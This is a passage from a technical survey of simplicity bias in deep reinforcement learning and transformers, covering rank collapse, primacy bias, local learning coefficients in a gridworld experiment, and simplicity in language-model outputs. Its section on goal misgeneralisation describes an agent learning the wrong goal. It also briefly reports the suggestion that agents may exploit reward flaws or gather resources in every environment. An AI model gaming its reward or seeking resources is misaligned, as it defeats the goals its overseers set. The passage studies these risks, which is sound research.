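A fall in rank is a simplicity bias in the sense that the network distinguishes between states in fewer ways. Gradient descent also tends to reduce rank in supervised learning, where this usually helps generalisation. Supervised labels are fixed, so an oversimplified function leaves errors that further training can correct. With bootstrapping, the oversimplified estimates become part of the next targets, which may then lack the same detail.

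Kumar and colleagues analyse the extreme case of a network that repeatedly learns from its own outputs, with no new information from rewards. If each round preserves 90% of a strong feature and 50% of a weak one, then after five rounds 59% of the strong feature remains but only 3% of the weak one. In practice, rewards restore some of the detail, but if too much disappears, the network gives similar values to states that require different actions. This bias comes from training and need not be present in the prior over functions.

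However, raising the rank does not reliably improve performance. To raise it, the team penalised the difference between the squares of the largest and smallest singular values. On small fixed datasets, this penalty improved DQN on all 16 Atari games tested, by a median of 74.5%. For agents that collected their own data, it raised the median score of Rainbow, an extension of DQN, by 20.6% but lowered DQN's by 11.5%. *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL* (2022) found that several other factors could confound the link between rank and performance, and that bootstrapping alone could not explain the collapse. Igl and colleagues found the opposite pattern in their image networks, where those that generalised badly relied on more directions. Effective rank is therefore a poor guide to whether a network has become too simple for its task.

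### Over-reliance on early experience

Many RL algorithms keep past experience in a replay buffer and train on it repeatedly. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) found that this can cause agents to overfit their first experiences and learn poorly from later ones. In an extreme test, they let a simulated four-legged robot collect 100 data points and updated its networks on them 100,000 times. They then trained it normally, but it had still not recovered after almost a million more steps.

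A second experiment tested whether the agent's later data caused its poor performance. An agent that made nine updates per step performed poorly. The team gave its replay buffer to a new agent with the same settings and fresh random weights, and the new agent quickly approached the best possible performance. The failing agent had therefore collected enough useful data but could not learn from them.

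To fix this, the team periodically reset some or all of a network's layers while keeping the buffer. They tested the resets on SPR, which plays Atari games, SAC, and DrQ, which learns control tasks from images. The scores below are averages of the middle half of the results, and the Atari scores use a different scale from the others.

| Algorithm | Layers reset | Score without resets | Score with resets |
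| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SPR | Last of 5 | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| SAC | All | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ | Last 3 of 7 | 569 | 762 |

The benefit of resets grew with the number of updates per step. With 32 updates, resets more than doubled SAC's performance. They helped even when the new weights were drawn with the same random seed as the originals, so the problem was not an unlucky starting point. Poor exploration did not always explain the problem either. In one task with rare rewards, an agent learned nothing even though it had reached the goal in about 2% of its episodes.

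In *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, Hussing and Voelcker (2024) trace these failures to value divergence, in which the network's estimates grow far too large, so overfitting may not be the main cause. A simple normalisation that prevented this divergence let agents make many updates per step without resets. On this account, early training still affects everything that follows, but through unstable estimates rather than a lasting preference for early data.

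### Recent work on plasticity

Loss of plasticity is a decline in a network's ability to learn from new data. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, tested how noise affects it in SAC agents on three simulated tasks. They measured plasticity by how much of the error on new, randomly shifted targets a network could remove in a fixed number of updates. On the two harder tasks, plasticity fell most at the start of training and noisy observations worsened the drop, while resets improved the agents' scores. On the easiest task, noise left the networks more plastic. In one of the hardest settings, the unmodified agent's value estimates diverged and the agent never recovered. The results therefore give some support to both plasticity loss and divergence as explanations of the primacy bias, but divergence did more damage where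 it occurred.

Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity*, focus on how each round of RL training begins from the previous round's solution instead of random weights. If every episode adds the same amount of data, the newest one makes up 1/k of the buffer after k episodes, or 0.1% after 1,000. The network already fits the old data, so the gradient comes mainly from the new data and shrinks as 1/k. The theory also includes a term for moving targets, and that term need not shrink at the same rate.

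The proposed solution, sampling recent experience more often, improved aggregate scores by between 13.7% and 30.1%, including for SAC agents with the SimBa architecture. Favouring old data led to worse performance than uniform sampling. The age of the data therefore matters even in networks whose random weights give simple functions. However, recent data also come from better policies, so these results don't show that stronger gradients caused the gains.

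Shrinking exploration can look like loss of plasticity. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (*Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) studied PPO, a widely used algorithm that learns only from the current policy's data. The policy adds Gaussian noise to each action, and the noise's standard deviation σ often shrinks during training. The team proves that, under certain assumptions, as σ shrinks, the gradients grow at least as fast as 1/σ and the curvature of the loss grows at least as fast as 1/σ².

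They then trained a simulated four-legged robot on a floor whose friction changed every two million steps. Standard PPO collapsed, but a version that penalized large weights did not. When the team removed the penalty but made σ follow the same course as in the successful runs, rewards were about as high, so the penalty had apparently worked by keeping σ high. A larger σ both widens exploration and steadies the updates, and this experiment does not separate the two effects.

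### Separating order from the prior

These experiments show that the order of experience can determine whether an agent learns a task at all, especially if it makes many updates on little data. None of them measured how probable the resulting policies were under the prior, so we cannot say how much of the outcome is due to the prior and how much to the order of experience. The prior also influences that order, because the initial weights determine the agent's first actions and therefore its first data.

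A direct test would be to train fresh networks on the final replay buffers of many trained agents, with each buffer's data in random order, until each network fits its buffer as well as the original agent did. The experimenter would then compare how the original agents and the fresh networks act in states outside the buffer. If each policy were about as common in both groups, the order of the data would have little further effect on the policy, given the final data. A third group, trained from fresh weights on the same data in the original order, would show whether any difference came from the order or from another factor, such as the number of updates. Repeating the test with a different spread of initial weights would show the effect of the prior.

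Every group would need the same training targets, such as the returns that actually followed each action. Otherwise, bootstrapping could reduce the rank of the fresh networks too, as it did in Kumar and colleagues' experiments. In the closest existing experiment, Nikishin and colleagues gave a failing agent's buffer to a new agent, but the new agent also collected its own data, and the team compared returns rather than policies. Even if the groups matched perfectly, posterior sampling would hold only for the data that the agents happened to collect. Predicting a policy from the prior alone would also require predicting those data, which depend on every policy the agent followed during training.

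## A gridworld agent that moves from simple to complex policies

The experiments on shifting data compared agents' returns but did not track how complex each policy became during training. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, tracked this complexity for an agent in a small gridworld. They first extended the posterior from classifiers to policies. The resulting theory predicts that an agent starts with simple policies that earn little and moves in sudden jumps to complex ones that earn more. Simplicity bias here means that the posterior, or training, tends towards weights that can vary in many ways with little loss of return.

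### A posterior based on regret

The posterior for classifiers kept only the weights that fit every training example. Returns have no such pass mark, so Elliott and colleagues use a gradual penalty. The regret G(w) is how far the expected return of the policy with weights w falls short of the best possible. After n episodes, the posterior is

p(w | D_n) ∝ φ(w) exp(−nG_n(w)),

where φ(w) is the prior density of the weights, D_n is the record of the episodes, and G_n(w) is an estimate of the regret from that record. After 100 episodes, for example, a regret of 0.1 reduces the density by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000, compared with weights that have no regret and the same prior density.

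The estimate uses importance weights to correct for the fact that earlier versions of the agent produced most of the episodes:

G_n(w) = (1/n) Σ [q_w(τ_i) / q_wᵢ(τ_i)] g(τ_i).

Here τ_i is the i-th episode, w_i is the weights that produced it, and q_w(τ) is the probability that the policy with weights w produces episode τ. The shortfall g(τ) is the best expected return from the episode's starting state minus the return the agent got. The environment's probabilities appear in both the numerator and denominator and cancel, leaving only the action probabilities. If an episode has two moves, and the old policy gave each a probability of 0.5 while the new one gives each 0.9, the importance weight is 0.81/0.25 = 3.24, so the episode counts for more than three times as much.

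Unlike a classifier's probabilities, rewards have no natural scale. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, but it concentrates the posterior as much as collecting ten times as many episodes would. To account for this, the theory multiplies the regret by an adjustable constant β, which is set to 1 above.

### Complexity as a volume

The theory measures complexity with the local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define it by counting the weights near a minimum that are almost as good as the minimum itself. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum. For small ε, and leaving out a logarithmic factor that sometimes appears,

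V(ε) ≈ cε^λ,

where c is a constant. With two weights and the loss w₁² + w₂², the almost-optimal weights form a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. With the loss w₁²w₂⁴, they stretch out along both axes and λ = 1/4. Making the tolerance 16 times smaller cuts the volume to 1/16 in the first example but only to 1/2 in the second. In general, each halving of the tolerance takes about λ more bits to specify the weights.

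If all d weights matter independently, λ = d/2. In neural networks, the weights are so redundant that λ can be far lower. Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, covers such models. Elliott and colleagues extended its main formula to RL by replacing the loss with regret.

The formula concerns the total posterior weight of a region U around a minimum. Its negative logarithm is the free energy, F:

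F = −log ∫_U exp(−nG_n(w)) φ(w) dw ≈ nG + λ log n.

On the right-hand side, n is the number of episodes, G is the estimated regret at the minimum, λ is the LLC at that minimum and log is the natural logarithm. A lower free energy means a more probable region. The two terms come from a rough approximation of the integral. The exponential is close to its largest value, e^(−nG), only where the regret exceeds the minimum by less than about 1/n. The weights that meet this condition fill a volume of about (1/n)^λ. The integral is therefore about e^(−nG) × n^(−λ), and its negative logarithm is nG + λ log n.

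The prior density φ adds only a term that does not grow with n, so with enough data, the simplicity bias in this formula comes from the shape of the regret function around each minimum. The spread of the initial weights, which had a large effect in the experiments with tanh classifiers, can still affect the outcome when n is small.

### The critical sample size

Suppose that a simple policy has regret G₁ and complexity λ₁, and a more complex one has a lower regret G₂ and a higher complexity λ₂. The simple policy has the lower free energy as long as

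n(G₁ − G₂) < (λ₂ − λ₁) log n.

The left side grows faster than the right, so with enough episodes the complex policy becomes more probable. Writing δG for G₁ − G₂ and δλ for λ₂ − λ₁, the switch happens at the critical sample size n*, where

n* / log n* = δλ / δG.

In the gridworld experiment, the average LLC was 29.5 in the first phase of training and 125.5 in the second, so δλ = 96. With an illustrative regret gap of 0.1, n*/log n* = 960, and n* is about 8,700 episodes. At 1,000 episodes, the simple policy's extra regret adds 100 to its free energy, but its lower complexity subtracts 96 × log 1,000, or about 663. At 20,000 episodes, the extra regret adds 2,000 and the lower complexity subtracts only about 951. The switch from the simple policy to the complex one is abrupt because probabilities depend exponentially on free energy. Once n is 10% above n*, the complex region is more than 10^30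 times as probable as the simple one.

### The mouse and the cheese

In the experiment, a mouse moves up, down, left or right on an 11 × 11 grid surrounded by walls. If it reaches the cheese after T steps, it gets a reward of γ^(T−1), where γ is slightly below 1, so shorter routes earn more. If it runs out of time, it gets nothing. The cheese is in the top-left corner in a fraction 1 − α of the episodes, and is equally likely to be anywhere in the rest. The agent is a network with 15 convolutional layers, trained with REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that makes actions more probable if high rewards follow them.

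The grid has only 14,520 combinations of mouse and cheese positions, so the team could calculate the regret exactly. At α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, training usually passed through three phases, with the regret staying level for long periods and dropping suddenly between them. Soon after the start, the mouse moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. Later it took a direct route towards the corner, one that passed through the cheese when possible. Finally it went straight to the cheese.

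The team trained 25 networks with different random seeds at this setting, which they chose because it gave the largest share of runs with two transitions. They estimated each network's LLC at several points in each phase. The last column of the table is calculated from the rules of the grid, assuming the mouse follows each policy exactly.

| Phase | Policy | Mean LLC | Standard deviation | Regret |
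| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Up or left at random | 29.5 | 6.4 | 0.51 |
| 2 | Towards the corner | 125.5 | 46.5 | 0.37 |
| 3 | Towards the cheese | 328.3 | 84.7 | 0 |

The LLC rose rapidly at each transition as the regret fell, a pattern the team calls "opposing staircases". Even the highest mean LLC is small for this network. Its layer sizes imply about 197,000 weights, so the LLC would be almost 100,000 if every weight mattered independently.

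Within the second and third phases, the LLC rose and then gradually declined, while the policy and the regret barely changed. Elliott and colleagues interpret the decline as gradient descent finding simpler ways to represent the same policy. This is a second kind of simplicity bias, because no improvement in return drives it. The size of the weights increased steadily throughout training, so it does not explain the decline.

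The team also varied α from 0.4 to 0.7 and γ from 0.97 to 0.99, again with about 25 seeds per setting. At γ = 0.99 with α = 0.6 or 0.7, the mouse always skipped the second phase and went directly from random moves to seeking the cheese. At γ = 0.98 and α = 0.7, it skipped that phase in some runs.

### How reliable the LLC estimates are

Mathematicians have derived learning coefficients, or upper bounds on them, for only a few types of network, including deep linear networks and three-layer networks (*Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, 2026). The team had to estimate the LLC of the mouse's network by sampling. Starting from the trained weights, they repeatedly added random noise while pulling the weights back towards low regret and the starting point. The estimate is the average rise in regret multiplied by a constant, which they set to 1,000.

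Dividing the estimates by 1,000 gives the average rise in the sampled networks' regret, which was about 0.03 in the first phase, 0.13 in the second and 0.33 in the third. The LLC is defined for very small tolerances, but a rise of 0.33 would make a perfect mouse almost as bad as the mouse in phase two. The estimates are therefore better evidence of how easily noise disrupts each policy than of the exact value of λ.

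Regret can also rise further when a policy starts with low regret. The return of a perfect mouse is about 0.86, so its regret can rise by up to that amount, whereas the regret in phase one can rise by only about 0.35. This difference alone could produce part of the staircase. However, the rise in phase one was less than a tenth of its maximum, so this limit did not keep the first LLC low. The team also tested whether the LLC was just a linear function of the regret and rejected this (p ≈ 0.0001).

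They also estimated the LLC using only episodes with the cheese in the corner, where the policies of phases two and three have the same regret. The estimated LLC still often jumped or changed its rate of growth when the mouse started to seek the cheese. These estimates were much noisier, but they suggest that the LLC can reflect changes in the network that do not show up in its regret.

### From the posterior to gradient descent

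The theory describes a posterior, but the mouse learned by gradient descent. Elliott and colleagues have not proved a link between the two and predict only a qualitative similarity. The idea that they are similar comes from research on supervised learning, where *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) proposed the "Bayesian antecedent hypothesis", which holds that every sudden transition in training has a corresponding transition in the posterior.

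They studied a tiny network that compresses six numbers into two and then reconstructs them. Its weights form regular polygons, and they derived the exact LLC of several. Going from a pentagon to a hexagon lowers the loss from 0.069 to 0.048 and raises the LLC from 7 to 8.5. The increase is 1.5 because the sixth corner fixes three weights that were previously free, and each contributes 1/2. Sampling confirmed that the main predicted transition occurs in the posterior. During SGD training, the loss also fell in steps as the LLC rose in steps.

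The match is looser in the gridworld. Each training step used 9,600 episodes, so the example's critical sample size of 8,700 would fall within the very first step. The team fitted a formula to the number of steps before the move from phase one to phase two:

steps ≈ −180 + 688α + 15.1 / (1 − γ).

For α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98 this gives about 990 steps, or 9.5 million episodes, roughly a thousand times the example's n*. Choosing a much smaller β would remove the discrepancy, but then the formula would no longer predict the timing. Elliott and colleagues expected raising α or lowering γ to push the mouse out of phase one sooner. Lowering γ did so, but according to the fitted formula, raising α by 0.1 delayed the transition by about 69 steps.

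The order of the phases raises a further difficulty. For the second phase to have the lowest free energy at any sample size, the first transition must add less complexity per unit of regret removed than the second:

(λ₂ − λ₁) / (G₁ − G₂) < (λ₃ − λ₂) / (G₂ − G₃).

With the LLCs and regrets in the table, the left side is about 690 and the right side about 540, so the formula predicts that the posterior would skip phase two and go directly from random moves to seeking the cheese at around 5,000 episodes. In training, however, 23 of the 25 networks passed through all three phases. The team's test for a linear relationship supports this comparison, because the LLC rose more per unit of return gained in the first transition than in the second.

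The mismatch could come from errors in the LLC estimates, from terms that the formula leaves out, or from gradient descent. Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps and may remain for a time at a policy that is easy to reach, even if that policy has little posterior probability at every sample size. The formula does help explain why larger values of α made skipping more common. Raising α from 0.4 to 0.7 increases the calculated regret gap between phases two and three by 75%, but the gap between phases one and two by only about 30%, so the middle policy becomes less competitive.

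The theorem also applies only if an optimal policy almost always receives the best possible return from its starting state. This holds when the environment is deterministic, as the grid is, even if the starting position is random. It fails in a game where the best move wins nine times out of ten, because even a perfect player sometimes loses. For minima that are not optimal, as the policies of the first two phases would have to be, the proof also requires a limit on how much the importance-weighted regret varies between episodes, and the calculation of n* relies on this limit. Finally, the proof assumes smooth activation functions, but the mouse's network uses ReLU units, which are not smooth.

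Phase one may not be a minimum. When the cheese is directly above the mouse, going up slightly more often would lower the regret. If small weight changes can make the agent do this, the plateau is a gentle slope or a saddle point, and neither λ nor the free-energy formula strictly applies there.

### Simplicity and the wrong goal

In phase two, the mouse has learned to seek the corner, although it is rewarded for finding the cheese. Researchers call this kind of failure goal misgeneralisation. In the team's main example, the mouse would still have been seeking the corner if training had stopped after 2,000 steps. An earlier study by Abdel Sadek and colleagues shows the extreme case, α = 0, where the cheese is always in the corner during training. The agent learns to go to the corner and keeps going there when the cheese is elsewhere.

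The free-energy formula may explain this. At α = 0, both goals have zero regret, so they differ only in the λ log n term, and more episodes of the same kind never favour the cheese. At α = 0.001, the calculated regret gap between the two policies is about 0.0006. If the LLCs stayed the same, the posterior would favour the cheese only after about 5 million episodes, of which about 5,000 would have the cheese away from the corner. By this reasoning, rare episodes that distinguish the intended goal from a simpler one can eventually correct the agent, but the total number of episodes needed may be very large.

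Elliott and colleagues suggest that the same trade-off could lead agents to exploit flaws in a reward, or to gather resources in every environment because one general habit is simpler than many specialised policies. The gridworld experiment tests neither idea. It uses a single small environment, and its simpler goal is also a step towards the intended one.

The result also does not show that training selects goals with short descriptions. "Go to the cheese" takes no more words than "go up or left at random", yet its LLC is 11 times as high. The LLC depends on the weights and the regret function, so two networks with exactly the same policy can have different LLCs, as the declines within phases two and three suggest. The coding-theorem bound concerns the length of a policy's shortest program, which does not depend on the weights that implement the policy, and nobody has shown that the LLC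 tracks this length for policies.

Other researchers have studied how the return varies with the weights around trained policies without using the LLC. Sullivan and colleagues (2022) plotted slices of this surface and found plateaus that ended in cliffs, where a small change in the weights sharply reduced the return. In *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin studied agents that earn a bonus for keeping their actions random. On chaotic systems with noisy observations, they found a relationship between this bonus and robustness to the noise. They could describe this relationship with complexity measures from statistical learning theory.

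## Simple sequences from untrained and pretrained language models

The gridworld agent started from random weights, but an agent built on a language model starts from pretrained ones, so any bias towards simple behaviour could come from the transformer architecture, pretraining or both. Simplicity bias is a property of the prior in an untrained model and of the function learned in training in a pretrained one. Goldblum, Finzi, Rowan and Wilson measured it in both kinds of model in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*.

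### Number sequences and GPT-3

Their first experiment used GPT-3, a language model from 2020. The team generated number sequences from formulas that combine 2 and the position i by addition, multiplication and integer division. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15. Each formula is a tree, with an operation at every branching point and a 2 or an i at every end. A sequence's complexity is the length of the shortest code for a tree that produces it. The team could compute this measure, unlike Kolmogorov complexity, because they could list every small tree.

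They then added up the log-probabilities that GPT-3 gave to the first 30 digits of each sequence. On average, the probability fell exponentially as complexity rose. The largest version, with 175 billion weights, gave simple sequences a higher probability than much smaller versions did, and it picked up the pattern after fewer digits.

GPT-3's training text presumably contains many simple number sequences, so this result reflects what the model learned rather than its architecture. The 30-digit limit may also exaggerate the trend. Thirty digits cover 20 terms of 0, 1, 2, 3, … but only ten full terms of the fourth powers 0, 1, 16, 81, …, so the model has fewer terms from which to infer the more complex rule.

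### Binary strings and GPT-2

Goldblum and colleagues tested GPT-2 models with random weights to separate the effect of architecture from that of training. They limited each network to two tokens, written here as 0 and 1, and generated one ten-character string from each of a million networks. They measured a string's complexity as the length of the shortest block that produces it when repeated, so 0000000000 has complexity 1 and 0101010101 has complexity 2. Strings with low complexity were exponentially more probable. Untrained networks also predicted the next character of a simple string more often than chance. Pretrained GPT-2 models had a stronger bias toward simple strings.

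This measure detects only repetition. The string 0000011111 has a short description, but it gets the maximum score of 10 because no shorter block generates it when repeated.

The team also generated 100,000 strings of 100 characters from each model and from coin flips. The coin-flip strings had an average complexity of 98.36. The averages for GPT-2 were as follows.

| GPT-2 model | Untrained | Trained |
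| --- | --- | --- |
| Base | 98.00 | 60.81 |
| Medium | 97.99 | 48.41 |
| Large | 98.00 | 46.34 |

All the differences from coin flips are highly statistically significant, but with so many strings even a tiny difference would be. The untrained models differ from coin flips by less than 0.4%. Coin flips score below 100 on average because half of all random strings end with the character they began with, so repeating a block of 99 characters is enough to generate them.

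The test statistics also imply that the untrained base model's scores varied so little that fewer than one string in 1,000 can have consisted of a single repeated character. A moderate preference for one of the two characters would fit the results for both the short and the long strings. If each network produced one character with probability 2/3, about 1.7% of its 10-character strings would be a single repeated character, nine times the rate for coin flips, but almost none of its 100-character strings would be.

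Training changed the strings far more. The trained models' averages and wide variation are close to what we would see if 39% of the base model's strings and 53% of the large model's repeated a very short block throughout, and the rest resembled coin flips. On this measure, the stronger simplicity bias of trained models may be little more than their well-known tendency to produce repetitive text.

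### Why an untrained model repeats itself

Two standard components of GPT-2, residual connections and shared input and output embeddings, could make a random network repeat its last token. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Residual connections carry this embedding through every layer while the layers add to it. The model then scores each possible next token by multiplying the result with that token's embedding, using the same embeddings as at the input. The last token has an advantage because its embedding is still part of the result.

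If each embedding consists of 768 independent draws from a standard Gaussian, the dot product of an embedding with itself is about 768, while the dot product of two different embeddings is near 0, with a standard deviation of about 28. If the layers added nothing, the last token would therefore score about 28 standard deviations above the average token. If they added a random vector ten times as long as the embedding, the scores would spread out tenfold, and the last token's advantage would shrink to about 2.8 standard deviations. It would then seldom have the highest score among 50,000 tokens, since the highest of the others is typically more than four standard deviations above average. It would still usually outscore a single other token, and the binary experiment had only one alternative.

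An untrained model may also favour a particular token regardless of the text. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, gave untrained transformers 10,000 random sequences and recorded the highest-scoring token after each. In a GPT-2-style model with 1.2 billion weights, one token scored highest up to 10.2% of the time, compared with 0.002% for an average token. The favoured token changed with the random seed. The effect was much weaker in a small model with the more recent LLaMA-2 design, where the favoured token scored highest after only six to nine of the 10,000 sequences.

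Li and colleagues traced the preference to the units in the feedforward layers. ReLU and GELU, a smoother version of ReLU, treat positive and negative values differently, which pushes the network's internal signals in a common direction whatever the input. The preferred token is usually the one whose embedding lies closest to that direction. Networks with only attention layers showed no such preference, but attention strengthened it when feedforward layers were present. Attention does this by averaging over many tokens, which cancels their differences and keeps what they share. The preference was strong even when they replaced the input tokens with random vectors, so that there was no last token to repeat.

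Teney and colleagues also studied sequences from untrained GPT-2 models. They started each model with one random token, always took the highest-scoring next token, and measured the complexity of the resulting 100 tokens by Lempel-Ziv compression. The standard model gave relatively simple sequences. ReLU units made them simpler, while tanh and sine units made them more complex. This fits the explanation by Li and colleagues, who proved that tanh units produce no common direction in a simplified network. Larger signals inside the layers also raised complexity, as we would expect if they outweighed the last token's embedding.

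Neither study removed the residual connections from a complete language model or gave it separate input and output embeddings, so it is unknown how much of the repetition comes from copying. Li and colleagues removed residual connections from simplified feedforward networks, and the signals then converged faster. Removing them from GPT-2 might therefore weaken the tendency to copy the last token but strengthen the preference for one particular token.

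The frequency of 0101010101 in the binary experiment would help to separate these explanations from a broader simplicity bias. If each network simply chose 1 with its own fixed probability, this sequence would appear at most one time in 1,024, the rate for fair coin flips. A tendency to copy the last token would also make it rarer. If untrained networks produced it more often than one time in 1,024, they would have to favour some patterns beyond plain repetition.

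### Simple outputs and simple rules

A complicated function can produce simple strings, as with the earlier models that write only zeros after an empty prompt but follow random tables after any other. More recent research has studied the function itself by examining how its output depends on its input. The finding that models often favor the same token whatever the text is evidence of a simple function, since a function that ignores its input is as simple as possible.

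Most of the research uses sensitivity. For a function with a 0-or-1 output, the sensitivity at a given input is the number of bits for which flipping that bit alone would change the output. PARITY, whose output depends on whether the number of 1s is even, has sensitivity N at every input of length N. A constant function has sensitivity 0 at every input.

*Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) trained transformers and LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network, on strings with random labels. Sensitivity rose in both during training, but the transformers ended with much less sensitive functions that fitted the data equally well. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) argued that this happens because, on long inputs, a transformer can fit a sensitive function only at a sharp minimum of the loss, where small changes in the weights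 ruin the fit.

Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, proved a result about random weights. Let K₀(N) be the number of inputs of length N at which a function has sensitivity 0. For a transformer with L layers and width D, random weights almost surely compute a function that satisfies

K₀(N) ≥ N^((D−1)/(2L) − 5)

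once N is large enough. Functions with fewer such inputs take up zero volume in weight space. The proof assumes that the transformer omits the small constant that normally prevents division by zero in layer normalisation. With that constant, the limits are even stricter, and no transformer can compute any non-constant function with a fixed margin of confidence at every input length.

The theorem rules out PARITY and also FIRST, the function that copies the first bit and ignores the rest. Flipping the first bit always changes the output of FIRST, so its sensitivity is 1 everywhere and K₀(N) = 0. Yet FIRST has about as short a description as a function can have. The theorem does not rule out MAJORITY, which reports whether most bits are 1s, because a single flip changes its output only when the numbers of 0s and 1s are nearly equal. Kövér and colleagues found that transformers learned MAJORITY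 reliably, and they conjecture that it has positive volume. The prior of a transformer therefore favours functions that ignore small changes in the input, which are not always the functions with the shortest programs.

The theorem is hard to apply to inputs of ordinary length. For the smallest GPT-2, with 12 layers and a width of 768, the exponent would be about 27. For strings of 100 bits, the formula would then require about 10^54 insensitive inputs, but only about 10^30 strings of that length exist. The result can hold only above roughly 200 bits. The team's experiments are more informative for short inputs. In them, the sensitivities of randomly initialised transformers were heavily concentrated near zero, and this bias persisted after training.

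Low sensitivity can be a handicap, and *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) uses it to explain why transformers fail to learn from some noisy datasets. The function that best predicts from noisy inputs is often less sensitive than the true one, so a transformer learns that function instead. LSTMs also fail on this task, but because they overfit.

### Simple hypotheses in context

A trained language model can also infer a rule from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Occam's Razor*, tested whether transformers infer the simplest rule that fits. They trained small models on random sequences from order-1 and order-3 Markov chains. In an order-1 chain, the probability of the next symbol depends only on the current symbol, while in an order-3 chain it depends on the last three. Every order-1 chain is also an order-3 chain in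 which the two earlier symbols make no difference, so both kinds of rule can explain an order-1 sequence.

The trained models used the simpler statistics for new order-1 sequences and the more complex ones for order-3 sequences. Deora and colleagues found the same pattern with linear regression and artificial grammars. They explain it by Bayes' rule. A flexible class of rules spreads its probability over many possible sequences, so each one gets less.

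The size of this effect follows from the λ log n term in the free-energy formula, where λ is half the number of free parameters in simple cases such as this one. With three symbols, an order-1 chain has 6 free probabilities and an order-3 chain has 54. After 1,000 symbols, the additional 48 add about 24 × log 1,000, or 166, to the order-3 chain's free energy. The order-3 chain therefore has the lower free energy only if it improves the log-probability by more than about 0.17 per symbol.

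This preference does not require any bias in random weights, because the models saw both kinds of chain equally often in training, and the best way to predict such a mixture is to use the simpler rule when it suffices. Deora and colleagues also gave GPT-4 short inputs with labels that fitted two rules, copying the first bit or taking the majority of the second, fourth and fifth bits. GPT-4 consistently copied the first bit, which random transformers almost never do on long inputs. The functions a trained model treats as simple can therefore differ from those its architecture favours.

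Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor*, connect this behaviour to how language models are trained. Prequential coding compresses a sequence one item at a time, using predictions based on the earlier items. A rule that can be learned from few examples soon gives good predictions, and therefore a short code. The code's total length equals the usual next-token loss, so pretraining favours models that infer rules that are both accurate and quick to learn.

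Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, apply the same idea to learning by changing the weights. With N training examples, the cost of a solution p is

L(p) + N × D(p),

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the solution and D(p) is the number of bits per example that its errors add. If a complex solution takes 500 more bits to describe but saves 0.1 bits per example, it becomes the cheaper one after 5,000 examples. The formula resembles the critical sample size in the gridworld, without the logarithm.

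The team tested it only on images of coloured digits, where the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. They estimated L(p) from how many examples a network needs to learn each feature, which makes the close match less surprising. They also suggest that pretraining shortens the description of some complex solutions, so that fine-tuning can reach them with less data. If so, a fine-tuned agent may adopt behaviour too complex for a network trained from scratch on the same examples, but the image experiments did not test this.

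### The volume around a trained language model

A more direct approach is to estimate how much of weight space produces nearly the same outputs as a trained model. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose start from the trained weights and move in a random direction until the KL divergence from the original model's outputs reaches a cutoff, usually 0.01 nats (about 0.014 bits). They repeat this in many directions and use the distances to estimate the region's size. Weighting the region by the distribution of the initial weights gives the probability that a random initialization falls inside it.

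For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights, the estimate was one in 10^360,000,000. That is about 39 bits per weight, more than the 32 bits computers commonly use to store one. Either the estimate is far too low or training has moved the weights to values that are very unlikely at initialisation. Underestimates are likely, because randomly sampled directions tend to miss the few in which the region extends furthest. Scherlis and Belrose reduced the problem by sampling more often along flat directions, but they do not know how close their results are to the true volume.

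Across Pythia's training checkpoints, the estimated volume fell rapidly at first and then more smoothly, so the model, like the mouse in the gridworld, became more complex as it learned. Unlike the mouse's LLC, the estimates changed with the cutoff almost as if every weight mattered independently. This may be because the cutoff is strict and requires the outputs to stay nearly the same, not just equally good.

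Scherlis and Belrose also tested the volume hypothesis, but only on image networks. A network they deliberately trained to do badly on a separate set of images had a smaller volume than a normal one, as the hypothesis predicts. Their method measures the region around a single setting of the weights, whereas the prior probability P(f) is the total over every region that computes the same function.

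Zhang and colleagues' polynomial measure, the effective degree, avoids the last problem because it depends only on a network's outputs. One version is the average degree of the fitted polynomial's terms, weighted by the size of their coefficients. In a network learning modular division, the effective degree rose while the network memorised its training examples, peaked around the time it began to generalise, and then fell.

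For text, they drew the paths between embeddings and penalised a high effective degree while fine-tuning BERT, a transformer that classifies text. Scores on three tasks rose from 70.3 to 71.1, from 86.7 to 87.7 and from 62.3 to 62.5, but only the second gain was clearly larger than chance variation between runs. They left long sequences to future work, so the measure has not yet been tested on a model that writes many tokens or takes many actions in a row.

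## Random changes to the weights of pretrained language models

An agent built on a language model starts from pretrained weights, so the functions it can reach most easily are those computed by nearby weights. Scherlis and Belrose estimated how far a trained model's weights can move before its outputs change noticeably. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) measured how often a random change to the weights makes the model better at a task. Researchers had already used random weight guessing on control tasks, and Gan and Isola applied it near the weights of pretrained models with up to 32 billion parameters.

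### Solution density

Let θ be the pretrained weights and s(θ) the model's score on a task. Solution density is the share of random changes that raise the score by at least a margin m:

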